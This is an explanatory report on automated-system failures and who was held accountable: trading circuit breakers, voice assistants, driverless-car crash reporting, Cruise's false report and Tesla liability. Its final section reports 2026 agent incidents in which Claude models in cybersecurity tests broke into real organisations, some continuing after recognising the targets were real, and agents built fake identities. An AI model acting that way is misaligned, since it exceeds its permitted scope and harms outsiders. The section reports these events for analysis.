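The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Trading resumed each time after 15 minutes, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. On 12 and 16 March, the index closed lower than when the pause began. The breaker gives traders time to find buyers and check their systems, but it can't reverse a fall caused by bad news, so the lower closes aren't evidence that it failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the pauses had worked as intended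 and calmed the market. But its members had helped to design or operate the system, and nobody can know what prices would have done without the pauses.

SEC (2020) reported that algorithmic trading had generally improved markets in normal conditions, but that some types could make periods of stress worse. The circuit breakers reduce this danger but don't remove it, because they act only after prices have fallen a long way.

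The market came close to another pause in April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 6 per cent on 4 April, one percentage point short of the threshold. On 7 April, the index swung from a loss of more than 4 per cent to a gain of more than 3 per cent because of a false report that the tariffs would be postponed, then fell again. The market-wide breaker responds only to falls, so it could not have paused the rise. The bands on single shares work in both directions, but as in 2010, a broad movement can stay inside them.

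### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would end trading for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell by 5 per cent within about 13 minutes of the opening. After the pause, its loss reached 7 per cent within a minute or two, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

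Economists call the likely explanation a magnet effect. An investor who plans to sell during the day and sees the index down by 6 per cent knows that another small fall will make selling impossible until the next day. Selling immediately makes sense, but if many investors do it, they cause the closure they were trying to avoid. The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, which left prices little room to settle after the first pause. In the United States, a market that resumes trading after a 7 per cent fall can fall by another 6 points before the next pause, and by another 13 before it closes for the day.

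The evidence for a magnet effect is only suggestive, because investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares also continued to fall later in January, after the rule had ended. But bad economic news alone doesn't easily explain why the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 per cent so quickly after a pause meant to calm investors.

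## What could virtual assistants do, and who checked that they were safe?

Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant matched each spoken request to one action on a list programmers had written in advance, so most mistakes were harmless, such as playing the wrong song. The list gave much less protection when an assistant read out text from the web, placed an order or passed the request to another company's software. The companies that sold the assistants did most of the safety checks themselves and had no general duty to report failures. Outside researchers found serious gaps in these checks. In one study, Amazon approved all 234 rule-breaking add-ons the researchers submitted.

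### From wake word to action

Google Assistant joined Siri and Alexa in 2016, and all three handled requests in roughly the same way. A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo, constantly processes the sound from its microphone to detect a wake word like "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When it detects one, it lights up and sends the audio that follows to the company's servers, where software converts the speech to text.

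The assistant then has to work out what the user wants. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), who worked at Amazon, describe in *Just ASK* how Alexa did this. Alexa chose an "intent", an action on the list, and filled in its "slots", the details of the request. For example, if a user asked for tomorrow's horoscope, Alexa would choose the intent *GetHoroscope* and put "tomorrow" in the *Date* slot. Alexa then sent the completed request to the program responsible for it, which returned text to read aloud or audio to play.

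A developer supplied sample sentences for each intent. Alexa used fixed rules to recognise them and a statistical model to recognise other ways of asking for the same thing. Some built-in actions also restricted what could go in a slot. For example, Alexa could complete a phone call only if the slot held something with a phone number, such as a local business.

Other companies could add their own intents by building "skills", which Google called "actions". Amazon had more than 25,000 skills by November 2017. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019) puts the number at 47,000 or more, including skills that locked doors and checked credit card balances.

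### What the fixed list prevented

If Alexa misinterpreted a request, it could choose the wrong action from the list but could not invent a new one. A skill with 50 intents could do 50 things, and its developer could test each one with unusual slot values. When no intent matched, Alexa apologised and did nothing.

Amazon also kept skills separate from Alexa's built-in functions. Those functions were unavailable while a skill was open, so a misunderstood question about a horoscope could not lead to an Amazon order. Kumar and colleagues explain that Amazon did this to stop outside developers from making Alexa worse for its users, but the separation also limited the damage a misunderstanding could do.

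However, the list controlled only which program ran, and some programs could do a wide range of things. "Search the web for an answer" was a single intent, but the answer could be any sentence published on the web. Other programs could spend the user's money or control who could enter a home. Third-party skills ran on their developers' servers, where Amazon could not inspect the code.

### Accidental activations

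The wake word was the first safeguard, since an assistant should do nothing until someone activates it. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this safeguard failed. The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to record when each speaker lit up, and checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

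The highest rate was 0.95 accidental activations an hour. Over all 134 hours, the worst speaker in the US tests, which used Microsoft's Cortana, activated by mistake at 54 different points, or about once every two and a half hours. A household that watched three hours of television a day might therefore expect up to about one accidental activation a day from such a speaker. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth of them lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences of a private conversation.

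Most of the mistaken activations were also hard to reproduce. In the most common case, the same audio activated the speaker in less than a quarter of the tests, so engineers could not fix the problem by only listing the words that caused it. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of secret wake words. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the lights and the companies' activation logs almost always agreed, so users could usually find out afterwards that a speaker had recorded them. The tests used television dialogue, which has more voices than most homes, so the rate of mistaken activations may be different for ordinary conversation.

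### Orders from the television and a message nobody sent

In January 2017, a San Diego morning show covered a six-year-old girl in Texas who had reportedly ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. When the presenter repeated "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", Echos in viewers' homes activated. The station said that some of them had ordered dollhouses, according to Fortune (2017).

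Snopes, a fact-checking website, could not confirm that any viewer had bought a dollhouse. Amazon told the site that Alexa asked customers to confirm every purchase by saying "yes". Voice purchasing was on by default, but customers could turn it off or require a spoken code, and they could return physical products for free. When Snopes tried to repeat the girl's order, Alexa did not offer a dollhouse for sale. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and each item needed its own confirmation.

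The first stage clearly failed, because the Echos could not tell a television presenter from a person in the room. The confirmation step probably worked. The main evidence is that Snopes found no viewers with unwanted dollhouses. This isn't conclusive, but a wave of unwanted $170 deliveries would have been hard to miss.

A similar confirmation step failed the following year. In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, said that an employee of her husband's in Seattle had received a recording of the couple discussing hardwood floors. ABC13's *Amazon* (2018) reports that Amazon confirmed the incident and blamed an "unlikely" string of events. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* gives the company's explanation, in which the Echo made four mistakes in a row:

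- It interpreted a word in the conversation as "Alexa".
- It interpreted what followed as a request to send a message.
- It asked aloud who the message was for, and matched the background conversation to a name in the contact list.
- It asked aloud whether that name was right, and interpreted more of the conversation as "right".

The two questions were meant to catch earlier mistakes, but those mistakes also made the questions more likely to fail. A couple who don't know they have activated a speaker are unlikely to be listening for its questions, and the speaker can mistake words in their conversation for answers. A code would have been a better check, since people rarely say a particular four-digit number by chance. But a code makes every message slower to send, and anyone who overhears it can use it.

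Amazon was probably right that this sequence was unlikely in any one home. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 million speakers each activate by accident once a day, or about 18 billion times a year in total. If the sequence had a one-in-a-billion chance of following each activation, it would still happen about 18 times a year. A company with so many devices can't dismiss a failure just because it is improbable.

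### Medical questions

Wrong answers can hurt people even if the assistant takes no action. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers written medical scenarios, including one in which a dinner guest has trouble breathing and her face looks puffy. The volunteers asked Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant questions in their own words for up to five minutes, then told the researchers what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that each action could cause.

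The table includes 394 attempts at a scenario. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Assistant | Attempts | Volunteer found no answer | Action could cause harm | Action could cause death | Harmful share of all actions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 27 | 18 | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All three | 394 | 226 | 49 | 27 | 29% |

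Alexa led to the fewest harmful actions mainly because it hardly ever gave a usable answer. Siri led to the most because it usually displayed a list of web pages, which gave volunteers something to act on. When volunteers chose an action, it was somewhat more likely to be harmful with Google Assistant than with Siri. Alexa's harm rate of 18 per cent is too uncertain to compare because it comes from only 11 actions. The volunteers trusted Siri most, partly because they could read its sources and see how it had transcribed their questions.

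The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail. They blamed the assistant alone for 13, the user alone for 20 and both for 11. In 24 of the 44, the volunteer had started with a complete and correct question. Some of these volunteers shortened the question after the assistant failed to understand it, and left out an important fact, such as a drug they were taking.

One volunteer told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and labelled it with part of the question. The volunteer concluded that it was safe to drink until 10 p.m., which the judges rated as potentially fatal. Setting an alarm is one of the most harmless actions on the list, but it was dangerous here only because the volunteer took it for medical advice.

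The study by Bickmore and colleagues shows that an assistant can give someone only part of the correct information when that person has no way of knowing what is missing. The percentages don't measure how often assistants harmed people in everyday use. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that a wrong decision could be dangerous, and 41 per cent of the volunteers had never used an assistant before. Nobody acted on the answers, and the study had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine.

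### A dangerous challenge

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a "challenge" to do. Alexa said it had found one on the web and told her to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, which can cause fires and severe electric shocks. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* quotes the reply as her mother posted it, including the name of the source website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021), the article Alexa used was reportedly a warning about such challenges.

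Alexa correctly interpreted the girl's request and searched for a challenge. Its error was selecting a passage from the article that gave the instructions without the warning. No later stage blocked the answer as dangerous or accounted for the possibility that the user was a child. Amazon updated Alexa after the mother's post, but blocking one answer, or even one type of question, leaves the rest of the web unchecked.

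### Who checked the skills?

Amazon reviewed each third-party skill before listing it, and Google had a similar process. Amazon's *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills* states that the company will reject or suspend a skill with prohibited content. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested both processes between April 2019 and July 2020 by submitting simple skills that broke the companies' rules. Some contained hate speech or banned advertising, and others collected children's names. The researchers added spoken warnings to the riskier skills and removed the prohibited content once a skill was approved.

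| | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa skills for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Other Alexa skills | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Google actions for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |
| Other Google actions | 201 | 104 (52%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills on the first attempt. The researchers then changed most of the others so that the violation appeared only after repeated use, and 38 passed on the second attempt. Reviewers normally tried fewer than three spoken responses per skill. They were also inconsistent, rejecting one skill twice for different reasons and then approving it with the same prohibited content. The researchers once submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

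Even an honest developer's mistake could easily get through such a short review. If a skill gives a bad response in one session out of 20, three test sessions will miss it 86 per cent of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). A reviewer would need 59 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Rare car crashes are hard to find by test driving for the same reason, but testing a skill takes much less effort. *SkillDetective*, a later research project, used an automated tool to test 54,055 Alexa skills against 52 policy requirements, so Amazon could have tested far more thoroughly than its reviewers did.

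Developers could change the code on their own servers after approval without another review, so more testing would not have solved the whole problem. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this architecture made reviewing skills a seemingly intractable problem, although the companies could have used their existing methods better.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for violations among skills already available to children. They tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills on Alexa and found 31 that broke the rules and another 34 that did not work. They found one violation among Google's 114 actions for children. The Alexa skills they chose had a privacy policy or poor ratings, which made problems more likely, so the share of violations among all children's skills was probably below 4 per cent. Skills that broke the rules were therefore much rarer than the 100 per cent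 approval rate might suggest, probably because few developers tried to publish them. Amazon responded to the study by adding more checks.

Other researchers found ways to attack assistants. Some hid commands in sounds that people could not hear or understand. Others showed that a malicious skill could imitate a legitimate one by using a similar name, or appear to close while it kept listening. Amazon let several skills share a name so that early developers could not claim all the best ones, while Google required names that sounded different from one another. Google's rule made impersonation harder but gave an advantage to whoever registered first.

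### People who listened to the recordings

Companies also employed people to transcribe samples of users' requests so that engineers could see what the software had got wrong. Kumar and colleagues report that Amazon regularly used such transcripts to train its speech recognition. This made the assistants more accurate, but they sometimes activated by accident, so the transcribers also heard conversations that people believed were private. Apple and Google suspended the practice after news reports about it in 2019, and Apple later restricted it to users who had agreed to take part.

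Regulators objected more to how long Amazon kept its recordings. The US government accused the company of keeping children's recordings indefinitely and ignoring parents' requests to delete them. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023). Samuel Levine of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, said in the Justice Department's announcement of the case that the law did not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

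Amazon agreed in May 2023 to pay a $25 million penalty and overhaul how it deleted data, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine* (2023) reports. According to the FTC, the settlement also required Amazon to delete children's inactive accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri, in a deal made public in January 2025. The plaintiffs claimed that Siri had recorded private conversations after being activated by accident and that Apple had shared them with others. Apple denied wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

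### Assistants built on language models

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models. Google began replacing Assistant with its Gemini models on home speakers that October. Apple postponed its rebuilt Siri in March 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it would base the new version on Gemini.

The earlier Alexa was well suited to such a change. Kumar and colleagues explain that Amazon deliberately kept intents and slots separate from the models that filled them in, so that engineers could replace the models without rewriting every skill. A language model can use the same functions and combine several of them to complete one request. If an assistant has 50 functions and uses one per request, a tester has 50 cases to try, ignoring differences in the slots. If it can use any five in a row, the tester has 50⁵, or 312.5 million, sequences to try.

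Amazon also planned to let Alexa+ use websites that had no Alexa skill. In its launch example, a user's oven breaks, and the assistant finds a repair service online, logs in, arranges the visit and then tells the user it has done so. That makes Alexa+ a general-purpose agent. Amazon could still require confirmation before a payment, but it could no longer list in advance everything the assistant might do before reaching that step.

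Language models may fix some of the older assistants' problems. They are much better at following a long question, so users have less reason to leave out the drug they are taking. But they compose their own answers instead of quoting a web page, so a user may have no source to check. The 2018 medical study tested software that looked up answers in a different way, so we can't use its error rates as evidence that the new assistants are either safer or more dangerous.

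Some Echo owners in the United States could once stop their speakers from sending voice recordings to Amazon. The company withdrew this privacy option in March 2025 because the rebuilt assistant's new features needed the computing power of Amazon's servers.

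## How did the public learn of failures, and who was held responsible?

How the public learned of a failure depended mostly on the type of machine. In the United States, companies have had to report driverless-car crashes to a federal agency since 2021, but nobody had to report a dangerous answer from Alexa. The crash-reporting rules rely on companies to tell the truth, and in 2023 Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its report. Prosecutors have mostly charged the people at the wheel. More recently, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over an Autopilot crash, and Britain passed a law that makes companies responsible for how their self-driving cars drive.

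### Where the information came from

The most systematic channel is a standing order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021, to report crashes involving automated driving. The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Before that, the agency heard about these crashes late and inconsistently. The table compares the order with the other US channels.

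| Channel | Who must report | What it covers | How soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigations | Nobody routinely; the agency chooses crashes and collects the evidence | Causes of a crash, with recommendations | About 20 months for Tempe | The full report and much of the evidence |
| NHTSA's order, 2021 version | Named makers and operators | Crashes with the system on in the last 30 seconds | One day for serious crashes, monthly for lesser driverless ones | Data on each crash, with some parts removed |
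| NHTSA's order, 2025 version | The same | The same, but fewer minor crashes | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser driverless ones | The same |
| Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries | Nobody separately; officials gather existing records | Deaths at work, with no exclusive code for robots | Once a year | Totals; researchers can apply to see descriptions of each death |
| SEC enforcement orders | Nobody routinely; the agency investigates | Violations of securities law | More than 14 months for Knight | The order, often after a settlement |
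| Press reports and voluntary databases, for assistants | Nobody | Whatever users or journalists notice | The same day, or never | Everything submitted or published, often unverified |

Employers must tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation or a hospital admission within 24 hours. The rule covers all machines, including robots, and researchers used these reports to find robot injuries that the census of deaths leaves out.

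An NTSB report can explain a crash second by second, but the agency investigates few road crashes. NHTSA's order covers far more crashes in much less detail. The order let Jang and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study driverless cars without asking the companies for their crash records.

Investigations also led to design changes. While the NTSB was examining the Tempe crash, Uber removed its braking delay and put a second operator back in each car. But the NTSB could not make Tesla limit where Autopilot worked. NHTSA has more power, and after its two-year investigation Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The recall came in December 2023, more than six years after the NTSB first criticised the design.

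### What the crash data leave out

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash as soon as they hear of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if they have not confirmed the facts. It also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but allegedly contributed, for example by braking so that another vehicle hit something. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

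Crash-reporting rules are looser for driver assistance than for driverless cars. If a driverless car knocks over a cheap road sign, the crash must appear in a monthly report because no other vehicle was involved. If a Tesla on Autopilot hits a wall and needs towing, the crash doesn't have to be reported unless an airbag opens, someone goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The 2021 rules required a report whenever a driver-assistance crash led to a tow, so any fall in reported Autopilot crashes after the new rules took effect in June 2025 may be partly due to the change.

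Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Many driverless cars send detailed records to their operator, while a privately owned car may send its maker nothing, so the maker relies on the owner to mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker may report more crashes simply because it has better data links. If one maker detects 90 of its cars' 100 reportable crashes and another detects 60 of 200, the second will report a third fewer crashes despite having twice as many.

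The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so no one can calculate crash rates from its data alone. Outsiders could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. These are among the most useful items for working out why a car crashed. A company has some reason to protect technical details from competitors, but little reason to keep the operating domain secret when the car is already carrying the public. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the car failed in conditions it was built for or should not have been driving there.

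The order doesn't cover failures unless they cause a crash. In Austin, most of the documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses came from the school district rather than from Waymo's crash reports.

The 2025 order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. The agency has announced plans to make the reporting rules permanent, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in 2026 the agency dropped a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of self-driving cars. Mandatory crash reports therefore remain the main federal source of public data.

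### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. Local News Matters (2024) reports that the taxi did not detect her underneath it and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

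The car had classified the collision as a side impact, so it moved out of traffic. That is reasonable after a minor side collision, but with a person under the car it was the most dangerous thing it could do.

Cruise filed the report that NHTSA's order required, but did not mention the dragging. Its staff met regulators the next day, and nobody described the dragging aloud, although some employees already knew about it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show the regulators the full video and had relied on it to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The California DMV said that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

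The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 of them to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. By January 2024, the Justice Department was also investigating Cruise (Liedtke, 2024).

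Cruise's fines came later and were small. The company agreed to pay California's passenger-service regulator $112,500. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. In November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Martha Boersch, a federal prosecutor, said companies "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators" (Claims Journal, 2024).

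The criminal case against Cruise ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain terms for three years. Cruise had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. Officials gave the company credit for investigating itself promptly after the false report.

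The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. The crash also contributed, because it led to Cruise losing its permits, its leadership and more than a year of commercial operation.

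Cruise might have survived if it had reported the accident honestly. A human driver had caused the first collision, and the company could change the software that made the taxi pull over. Regulators would still have had good reason to suspend the service until Cruise made that change. By hiding that the taxi had dragged a pedestrian, Cruise also gave them reason to doubt everything else it had told them.

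Regulators discovered the omission within weeks, which is encouraging. But this crash was unusually hard to hide because the victim was badly injured, emergency crews responded and several agencies were asking questions. Nobody knows how often companies leave important facts out of reports on less serious crashes.

### Who faced criminal charges

The operator of the Uber car in Tempe was the only person prosecuted for that crash. Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

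A Tesla owner whose car ran a red light on Autopilot near Los Angeles in 2019, killing two people, also received probation. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but brought no charges against Tesla.

Prosecutors can more easily prove that one driver was looking at a phone than that a company's many separate decisions amount to a crime. At Uber, different people may have chosen the braking delay, removed the second operator and failed to check the recordings. Each could argue that the others' safeguards should have prevented a death. The driver was therefore the most exposed to prosecution, despite having the least control over the design.

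US securities law addresses this problem by requiring a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls every year. This makes it harder for the executive to claim after a failure that the controls were someone else's job. But an executive can still certify controls that contain a fault nobody has looked for, and when Knight's controls failed, the SEC penalised the company without charging its chief executive.

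### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Civil courts have gone further than criminal ones in assigning responsibility. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver bent down to look for his dropped phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

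The driver settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads, monitored them with a camera and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for its owner in three months, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A strikeout locks a driver out of Autopilot for a time after repeated warnings. One came on the same trip as the crash, and an expert for the victims said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

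Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, until a specialist hired by the victims' lawyers recovered it from the car's computer. Lawsuits can uncover evidence missing from crash reports, but only if someone can afford to pursue them for years.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the appeal was still open in November.

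The size of the award may change even if Tesla loses. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The judge calculated that limit from the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. In July 2026, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the court should use only Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cap the punitive damages at $127.7 million and the total at about $170 million.

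Since the verdict, Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. One concerned a 2023 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the Tesla's driver. The settlement terms are confidential, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Settlements compensate victims sooner, but they keep evidence from being tested in public.

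### Should the maker pay?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue against Tesla's liability in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say the jury judged a 2019 car by later standards, because few cars then had the three features it lacked. They add that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have caused rear-end collisions by stopping the car for hazards that weren't there, and that everyone already knew it was dangerous to drive through a stop sign while looking for a phone.

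The hindsight argument is fairly strong for the braking feature but weak for the other two. Cadillac was selling a car with a driver-monitoring camera by 2018, and the NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to restrict where Autopilot worked. The argument about obvious danger also does not address part of the victims' case. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports their claim that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was. A driver who wrongly believes the car will stop by itself does not see the danger as obvious.

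The Chamber also argued that such claims could discourage makers from offering driver assistance. The victims argued only that a car with Autopilot needed the three features, so a maker could avoid similar claims by leaving out driver assistance, even if it prevented more crashes than it caused. Suppose a system prevents 100 crashes and causes 20, and each crash costs $1 million. The system saves society $80 million, but its maker may have to pay $20 million for the crashes it caused and gains from the ones it prevented only through higher sales.

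Lawyers who represent injured people reply that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer designs, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. Punishing one driver also does little to change how the next one behaves, and only the maker can fix every car at once, for example with a software update that lengthens the lockout.

The incentive problem is smaller for driverless taxis. The company that runs them would have to pay for the crashes they cause anyway, much as a taxi firm pays for its human drivers' mistakes. If its cars crash less often than human drivers do, it pays less in claims, so it keeps some of the benefit of being safer.

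Courts have not settled when makers of driver-assistance systems should face punitive damages. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected them in a suit over the Delray Beach crash, because Tesla had met industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers. Later that year, the Key Largo jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages over another Autopilot crash in Florida. This uncertainty makes it hard for makers to judge how much safety is enough.

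### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain tried to settle who would be responsible before self-driving cars went on sale. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives.

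A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the car gives them enough warning. If they don't take over, they lose their immunity once the warning period ends. For cars with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator oversees each journey.

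If a company's self-driving car breaks traffic law in Britain, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company does not simply take the driver's place in criminal court, but it can be prosecuted if it withholds safety information or gives false information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable too. A company that acted as Cruise did could face these charges in Britain.

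A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. The car's insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims do not first have to prove a software defect, a process that took more than six years and a jury trial in Florida.

The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who, much like the NTSB, investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. It makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. This offence matters most for driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, because the immunity does not cover them, and a British driver who looks for a phone while using one is still legally the driver.

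None of this has yet had a serious test. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and much will depend on how regulators interpret "careful and competent". Careful and competent human drivers still crash, so a company and an inspector could disagree about whether a particular death shows that a car fell below the standard.

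## How do the failures of general-purpose agents compare with the earlier ones?

Several of the most serious agent failures of 2026 began with mistakes that factories and trading firms had made before. Staff assumed without checking that a test was cut off from the internet, or investigated a warning and let the test continue. Unlike the earlier systems, the agents searched for another route when something blocked them. In July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These incidents exposed data and disrupted computer systems but caused no known injuries.

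### How a language-model agent works

In a language-model agent, an ordinary program connects a language model to tools such as a web browser and a command line. A person types a task, and the model generates text requesting an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or uses up its budget. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which investigators can read afterwards. Developers train models for this work partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic scorer rates attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

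Unlike Knight's router or the older Alexa, an agent with a command line can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands on the same computer. Tasks given in ordinary language also leave many limits unstated, because people assume that a researcher looking for health statistics will not break into a government website. The same model may write software and attack practice targets on the same day, so it has no fixed operating domain. Its developer may also replace it within months.

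### Tests that were not sealed off

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in these runs was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was live because Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other.

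| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
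| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Factory workers have been hurt in a similar way by robots they thought were switched off. Anthropic's tests had no equivalent of lockout, and the company accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have revealed the problem.

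However, a worker who locks out a robot is protecting himself, while Anthropic's tests endangered outsiders who did not know about them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. The false assumption also changed how Claude behaved. Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise because its instructions had ruled out reaching anything real, whereas a robot arm moves the same way whether or not anyone thinks it is off.

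Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a tester who examined 1,000 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing none of them. But four of the six came from one scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Checking the scenario would have been a much better way to find the name clash than watching more runs.

Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, had similar trouble. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the institute found agents creating fake online identities while it tested models from both companies. The agents directed some of their activity at real people.

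### The warnings before Hugging Face

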